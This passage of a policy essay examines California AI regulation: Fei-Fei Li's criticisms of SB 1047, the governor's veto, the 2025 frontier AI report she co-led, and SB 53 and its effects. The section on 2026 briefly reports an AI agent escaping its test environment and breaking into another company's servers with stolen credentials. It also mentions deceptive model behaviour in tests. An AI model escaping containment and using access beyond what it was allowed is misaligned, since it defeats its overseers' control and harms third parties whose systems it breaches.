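At the same prices, a fine-tuning run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $60 million, so the $10 million floor made no difference in 2024. It mattered for later years because, starting in 2027, regulators could lower the computing threshold but could not change the floor.

### Li's objections

Li (2024) called SB 1047 well-meaning in a Fortune opinion article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill. She argued that SB 1047 would punish developers, "shackle" open-source work and cripple academic research while failing to address AI's actual harms.

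#### Liability for other people's misuse

Li wrote that the bill held the original developer liable when somebody else misused a model, and that no developer, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could predict every use. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, replied in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that the bill required only reasonable safeguards against a short list of extreme harms, not predictions of every use. It also did not apply to budding coders who could not spend $100 million on a training run.

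They had less assurance about fine-tuning. On 6 August the bill still had no minimum cost threshold for fine-tuning, and starting in 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the computing threshold. Until the amendments of 15 August, a start-up that built on other companies' models could reasonably worry about this.

Large developers had a better complaint, which the Assembly committee raised even though it backed the bill. The June draft held the original developer responsible for its model until somebody else's fine-tuning reached nearly a third of the original computing threshold. The committee doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens.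 A user could therefore alter a model with a tiny fraction of the fine-tuning needed to shift responsibility away from its developer.

The penalty of perjury made this worse, since an executive had to certify compliance with a standard that depended on what strangers might do. Wiener's amendments removed that penalty. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, and limited responsibility to harms that the developer's model had caused or "materially enabled". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that under this limit, a developer would not be liable if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model without the developer's help. With these changes, Li's objection depends on whether a company should ever be liable for foreseeable misuse by others, as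 it sometimes is under negligence law.

#### Open-weight models and the "kill switch"

Li's most influential claim was that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might delete, and that the requirement would "devastate the open-source community".

The committee had addressed this fear in June, explaining that developers could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model, so downloaded copies would not contain it. Its draft was somewhat ambiguous, because it limited shutdown to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but listed "a covered model" without that limit. But the draft also classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the limit applied to a copy on a university's own machines. Li's reading was already weak in early August, and it became untenable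 by the end of the month, when the final text applied the limit to both covered models and derivatives.

A small part of Li's argument still holds. The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines of customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. After such a shutdown, a researcher sharing the customer's system could lose access to an open model, though the copy would be undamaged.

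The rule on release was a much bigger problem for open-weight developers, and Li did not discuss it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer fix a dangerous flaw or withdraw the model, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers. It therefore has to be confident about other people's modifications before release. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, which is hostile to the bill, argued for this reason that the bill would make it hard to develop or use large open models in California.

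According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener answered that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening open models. He pointed to the $10 million floor and the "controlled by the developer" wording. These provisions protect people who download a model, but they don't help the company deciding whether to publish one, and for the most capable models the burden on that company was real. Whether it was excessive depends on how dangerous those models turn out to be, because a mistaken release does more harm when nobody can undo it.

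#### Universities and public research

Few universities could have trained a covered model in 2024. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but argued that the bill could still affect universities indirectly. They might lose access to the open-weight models they study, and their own models might one day be large enough for the bill to cover if governments gave them the computing power they needed.

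The first effect depends on how companies would have reacted. Meta had released Llama 3.1, its largest open-weight model, two weeks before Li's article. Meta said the training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, under two-fifths of the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have covered the model, though it might have covered its successors. Li offered no evidence that Meta or anyone else would stop publishing models, and the bill was vetoed before its effect could be observed.

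The second effect is weaker. A university that could spend more than $100 million on computing for one model could also afford to test it. The bill's definition of a developer might also have left out public universities, because it covered individuals, companies and other "nongovernmental" organisations. Stanford would have counted as a developer, but the University of California would have had a fair argument that it did not.

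Li also called for public investment in AI but did not mention that SB 1047 proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Wiener said it would let start-ups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large systems. The legislature would still have had to find the money later, so the plan was far from the "moonshot" Li had urged President Biden to pursue. But it addressed a need she has spoken about for years, and she should have told her readers about it.

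#### Present harms and the threshold

Li was right that SB 1047 did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Wiener had written it to address catastrophes, and other bills dealt with other harms. By the end of September the governor had signed more than a dozen laws on specific AI risks. The gaps Li identified were a reason to pass other bills, and they would be an objection to SB 1047 only if it competed with those bills for money or attention.

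Her criticism of the threshold is stronger. She called it arbitrary, though she misdescribed it as computing power "or" cost when the bill required both. The committee conceded that models trained with 10²⁶ operations might prove harmless and that models trained with a tenth as many might one day be dangerous, so it let regulators revise the computing figure. They could not revise the $100 million figure, so as computing got cheaper, a dangerous model could have fallen outside the law because it cost less than that to train.

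Marcus criticized Li most sharply for not mentioning weapons of mass destruction or attacks on infrastructure, the harms for which Wiener wrote the bill, and for proposing no other way to prevent them. Yoshua Bengio (2024), who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, also disagreed with her. In a reply that Fortune published on 15 August, he defended the bill as good for both consumers and innovation. Legislators now had conflicting advice from two eminent scientists.

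### Andreessen Horowitz and disclosure

The article's author line describes Li as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI". Neither the line nor the text mentions World Labs, or that one of its lead investors, Andreessen Horowitz, was campaigning against the bill. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected to these omissions after the veto. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had cited Li's article, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had praised her as California's top AI academic. Lovely wrote in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that none of them mentioned the company either. Li does not appear to have answered the criticism in public.

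Li's direct stake in the bill was small, because a single covered training run would have cost nearly half the money World Labs launched with. Her investor Andreessen Horowitz had a larger stake, since it backed many AI companies. Her article said the bill would hurt "little tech", a phrase the firm had made its political slogan a month earlier. But she had been asking for public computing and open research long before World Labs existed, and she might well have written the same article without an investor.

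Li's interest in World Labs doesn't make her arguments right or wrong. The bill's wording contradicts her claim about the kill switch. Her worry about fine-tuning holds up because the committee, which had no stake in World Labs, did the calculations and shared it. The bill's supporters also had interests. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave up his stake in the AI security start-up Gray Swan that July after opponents said it could profit from the law.

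Disclosure matters to readers who can't check an argument and have to trust the person making it. Pelosi invited readers of her statement to trust Li in this way, and Li's title at Stanford gave them a reason to. One sentence about World Labs and its investors would have let them decide how much to trust her.

### The veto

Both houses passed SB 1047 in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

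Li's influence on these reasons is easy to overstate. Newsom shared her doubts about the threshold, but his message does not mention kill switches, open-source software, academic research or liability for misuse. He also rejected the view of some of the bill's opponents that there was no problem to solve. He wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action" and that a California-only law might be justified if it was based on evidence.

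Newsom's two main complaints imply conflicting changes to the bill. The law should cover more small models if they can be as dangerous as large ones, but it would leave out many large models if it covered only high-risk uses. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener made a similar point, complaining that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

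Regulating by use was a real alternative. Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, had contrasted SB 1047 with Colorado's approach, which depends on the business sector or application. That approach suits programs that screen job applicants or approve loans, but it fits Wiener's central case badly, because a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon may run in an ordinary chat window, which no list of high-risk settings would include. Newsom responded by asking outside experts for new guardrails, and Fortune (2024) reported that Li would lead the group.

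## The 2025 California report on frontier AI and the law that followed

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked Li and two others to advise California on AI guardrails. The other two were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court who ran the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley. Their advice came out on 17 June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues.

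Twenty-three people put their names to the report: the three co-leads, lead writers Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie, five senior advisers, and a writing and editing group of thirteen. They released a draft in March 2025. Its 24 named reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had publicly answered Li's article against SB 1047. More than 60 public comments followed. Academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them.

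As a co-lead, Li is responsible for the report's conclusions. Nobody outside the group can tell which conclusions she argued for, because the group published no account of who wrote or insisted on what. The report listed only her Stanford post, although she was also running her AI company, World Labs, at the time.

### "Trust but verify"

The report's central idea is "trust but verify", under which government relies on what developers know about their own models, makes them disclose more of it, and arranges for outsiders to check the disclosures.

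The argument has three premises. First, developers know far more about their models than regulators do, and publish little of it. On an index of public disclosure that Bommasani helped create, major developers averaged 31% for what they revealed about reducing risks and 15% for their models' effects after release. Second, evidence about the gravest risks is incomplete, so legislators face what Bengio's international panel of experts had called an "evidence dilemma", in which they may act too early on weak evidence or too late on strong evidence. Third, early choices are hard to reverse. The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a student's runaway program infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day, and many of the weaknesses behind such attacks remained afterward.

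The group concluded from this that policy should start by producing evidence. The third premise also counts against hasty regulation, since a bad rule can become as entrenched as a bad network design. Disclosure rules are a reasonable answer to both worries. They are less burdensome than a ban if the danger turns out to be small, and they give legislators evidence to act on if it turns out to be large.

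The report's main cautionary example is tobacco. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and the companies' own studies agreed, but the companies paid for a campaign to make the science look unsettled. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet. The companies settled with the states in 1998, at a cost of $200–240 billion over the first 25 years.

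The tobacco case is a better argument for outside checking than for gathering evidence before legislating. The Surgeon General established the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1964 without the companies' files, so by then legislators had enough evidence but lacked the will to act. A disclosure law could likewise produce excellent evidence about AI that nobody acts on.

Energy is a closer parallel, because the harm lay in the future and the evidence came from models. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. But climate models rest on well-understood physics, and no comparable theory predicts what a larger AI model will be able to do, so AI developers may not have the foreknowledge that Exxon had. The group added that it was not accusing AI developers of the same motives, and some commenters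 pointed out that AI companies already publish safety tests voluntarily.

The choice of cases is another weakness, because the warnings proved right in all three main ones. The US rules on recombinant DNA research would have been a useful contrast. The National Institutes of Health imposed strict controls in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, when the feared accidents didn't happen. That episode suggests early rules can be easier to reverse than the group assumed.

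### What the group recommended

The first recommendation is public disclosure in five areas: where training data comes from, how a developer manages risk, how it protects its model weights from theft, how it tests a model before release, and how people use the model afterwards. The group argued that most of this would be a small burden on developers, because they already produce the information for their own use.

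The group's second recommendation was third-party assessment, meaning tests by people with no commercial tie to the developer, because developers can't disclose problems they haven't noticed. A company's terms of service may forbid an independent researcher from testing whether its chatbot will explain how to culture a dangerous virus, and the company could close her account or sue her for trying. The group proposed a safe harbour, a legal protection for good-faith testing like the one that security researchers have. It also wanted a channel for sharing findings with other developers, since a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on other models.

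Whistleblowers can reveal problems that disclosure and testing miss. Existing laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but an employee who learns that her company is about to release a model in breach of its own safety policy may have no illegal act to report. The group therefore suggested protecting good-faith reports about risk and asked legislators to consider covering contractors as well as employees.

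Under adverse event reporting, an authority would collect reports of harmful incidents involving AI systems already in use, much as happens with aircraft and vaccines. Developers would have to report incidents, and users could choose to. The authority would pass each report to whichever agency already handles that kind of harm. Bommasani and colleagues advised starting with a narrow list of reportable harms and widening it later, because too many trivial reports would make the serious ones hard to find.

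The last recommendation concerns thresholds for deciding which developers a law covers, which can be based on the developer's size, the resources used in training, the model's measured abilities or its impact on the public. The group cautioned against using size, because a small firm such as DeepSeek can build an influential model, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Training compute is easy to estimate in advance but predicts risk poorly, so the group would use it only as a first filter, if at all. Measured risk and impact fit the purpose best, but no tests were yet reliable enough to write into law.

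### Catastrophic risk and the questions left open

The group took catastrophic risk seriously without estimating its probability. It adopted the international panel's classification, in which scams, bias and privacy violations are established harms, while the evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of human control is unclear but growing. It also argued that policy need not wait for damage, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do harm.

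The final version added that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the March draft. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test in their field, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group also strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on compute, said more about models that companies use internally, and clarified that the safe harbour was for researchers, not developers.

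The report took no position on any particular bill and did not cover jobs, the environmental effects of data centres or many forms of misuse. It recommended no standard for liability, the subject of Li's first objection to SB 1047. It said that openness about safety could reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits, but not when a developer should pay for harm others do with its model.

### From the report to SB 53

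Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature in 2025. In July, three weeks after the report, he expanded it to require transparency from the largest developers. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from his office, credits the group's recommendations. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying then removed safety and liability provisions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

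| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Compute at most a first filter; no threshold by company size | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Protocol, testing and reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Disclose safety, security and testing practices | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
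| Outside assessment | Annual audit from 2026 | Independent testing, with a safe harbour for testers | No audit or safe harbour; disclose any use of outside assessors |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | Consider contractors, and reports of lawful but risky conduct | Employees whose work concerns critical safety risks |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users; narrow at first | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
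| Shutdown capability | Required | No recommendation | Not required |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, 30% for later violations, plus damages | No recommendation | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Public computing | CalCompute | No recommendation | A consortium to plan CalCompute |

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) took most of its structure from the report, which it cites in its findings. The law requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but its biggest omission is that no outsider has to verify compliance.

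The law also departs from the report in how it sets thresholds. It uses compute as a first filter, as the group suggested, but its second test is revenue, a measure of company size. A small developer with a dangerous model is therefore exempt from most of the duties. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day require another law.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protection to a small group of employees. Most staff have no claim under that provision, but they still have some protection because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework, and California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a breach of state law. Contractors have the least protection, along with employees outside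 safety teams who see a danger that the framework doesn't cover.

### How the law worked in 2026

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The California group had used the phrase "currently benign" a year earlier to describe deceptive behaviour by models in tests.

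OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself. The state considered it below SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law defines a critical safety incident mainly by injury, death or catastrophic damage, and this was a theft of access that physically hurt nobody. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. He has a point about reporting, because that bill counted a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm as a safety incident, even if nobody was hurt.

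The report is partly responsible. It supported oversight of internal testing, but it designed incident reporting for products already in use and recommended starting with a narrow list of harms, with the expectation that the state would widen the list as it learned more. In August, OpenAI asked for something similar, proposing that developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, including attempts to get past another company's security and reach its confidential data. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had once opposed the law.

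California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and deceiving the public about safety. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The group had predicted this kind of case when it wrote about the 1988 internet worm, saying that courts apply old law to new technology when targeted rules are missing.

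*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had by then signed bills on independent audits. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes his office describing them as the first such standards in the country. The bills address the part of "trust but verify" that SB 53 had left out.

The federal government has tried to stop states from making such laws. When the report came out, Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. Two weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. SB 53 was still in force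 in November 2026, and New York and Illinois had passed similar laws.

### Too weak, or too much

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, says California did too little. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

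This is a fair criticism of the law, and it applies in part to the report. The report called transparency insufficient without verification and described the benefits of outside assessment at length, but it never recommended that the state require it. A legislature under pressure from industry could therefore drop audits and still claim to be following the report's advice.

In *Trust but Verify*, a follow-up with Singer as lead writer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) accept much of this. They call SB 53 a first step and want stronger outside assessment and better information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, is a co-author, but Li and Chayes are not.

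Critics on the other side told the group that California lacked the expertise to regulate AI, that companies were already acting voluntarily, and that each state's rules would add to the cost of complying with the others'. The group replied that states should align their rules and that reporting costs arise only when something goes wrong. The reply is persuasive for large developers, most of which had published safety frameworks before the law required them. A company can also drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, and SB 53 makes that harder. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

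The report invited regulation despite attempts to keep it neutral. It said the opportunity to set rules might not last, and Wiener took that as a call to act "with haste", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

### Does the report contradict Li's article?

The two texts agree on thresholds and on protecting research. Li called SB 1047's threshold arbitrary in August 2024, and the report explains in detail why training compute is a poor measure of risk. Li also feared that the bill would cripple academic work, and the safe harbour would give academics a legal protection they lacked.

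The texts differ more on open-weight models. Li's article treats them as something the law should protect. The report says they benefit science and competition and that their developers disclose more on average, but it also says malicious users may find them easier to misuse, a risk her article doesn't mention.

The report does not repeat, defend or withdraw Li's objections to liability and the "kill switch." SB 53 then avoided both disputes because it does not require a shutdown capability or make developers liable for other people's misuse.

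Li's article and the report she co-led ten months later conflict mainly over which harms deserve a law. The article raised bias and deepfakes but not weapons or attacks on infrastructure, two dangers that the report examined at length and for which it found growing evidence. The report also counts simulation and reasoned prediction as evidence, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Li's call for science rather than science fiction.

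Li could consistently reject SB 1047's duties and support disclosure, testing and incident reports. On catastrophic risk, she may have changed her mind as the evidence grew, or accepted her co-authors' judgement on a subject she cared about less, but she has not explained which.
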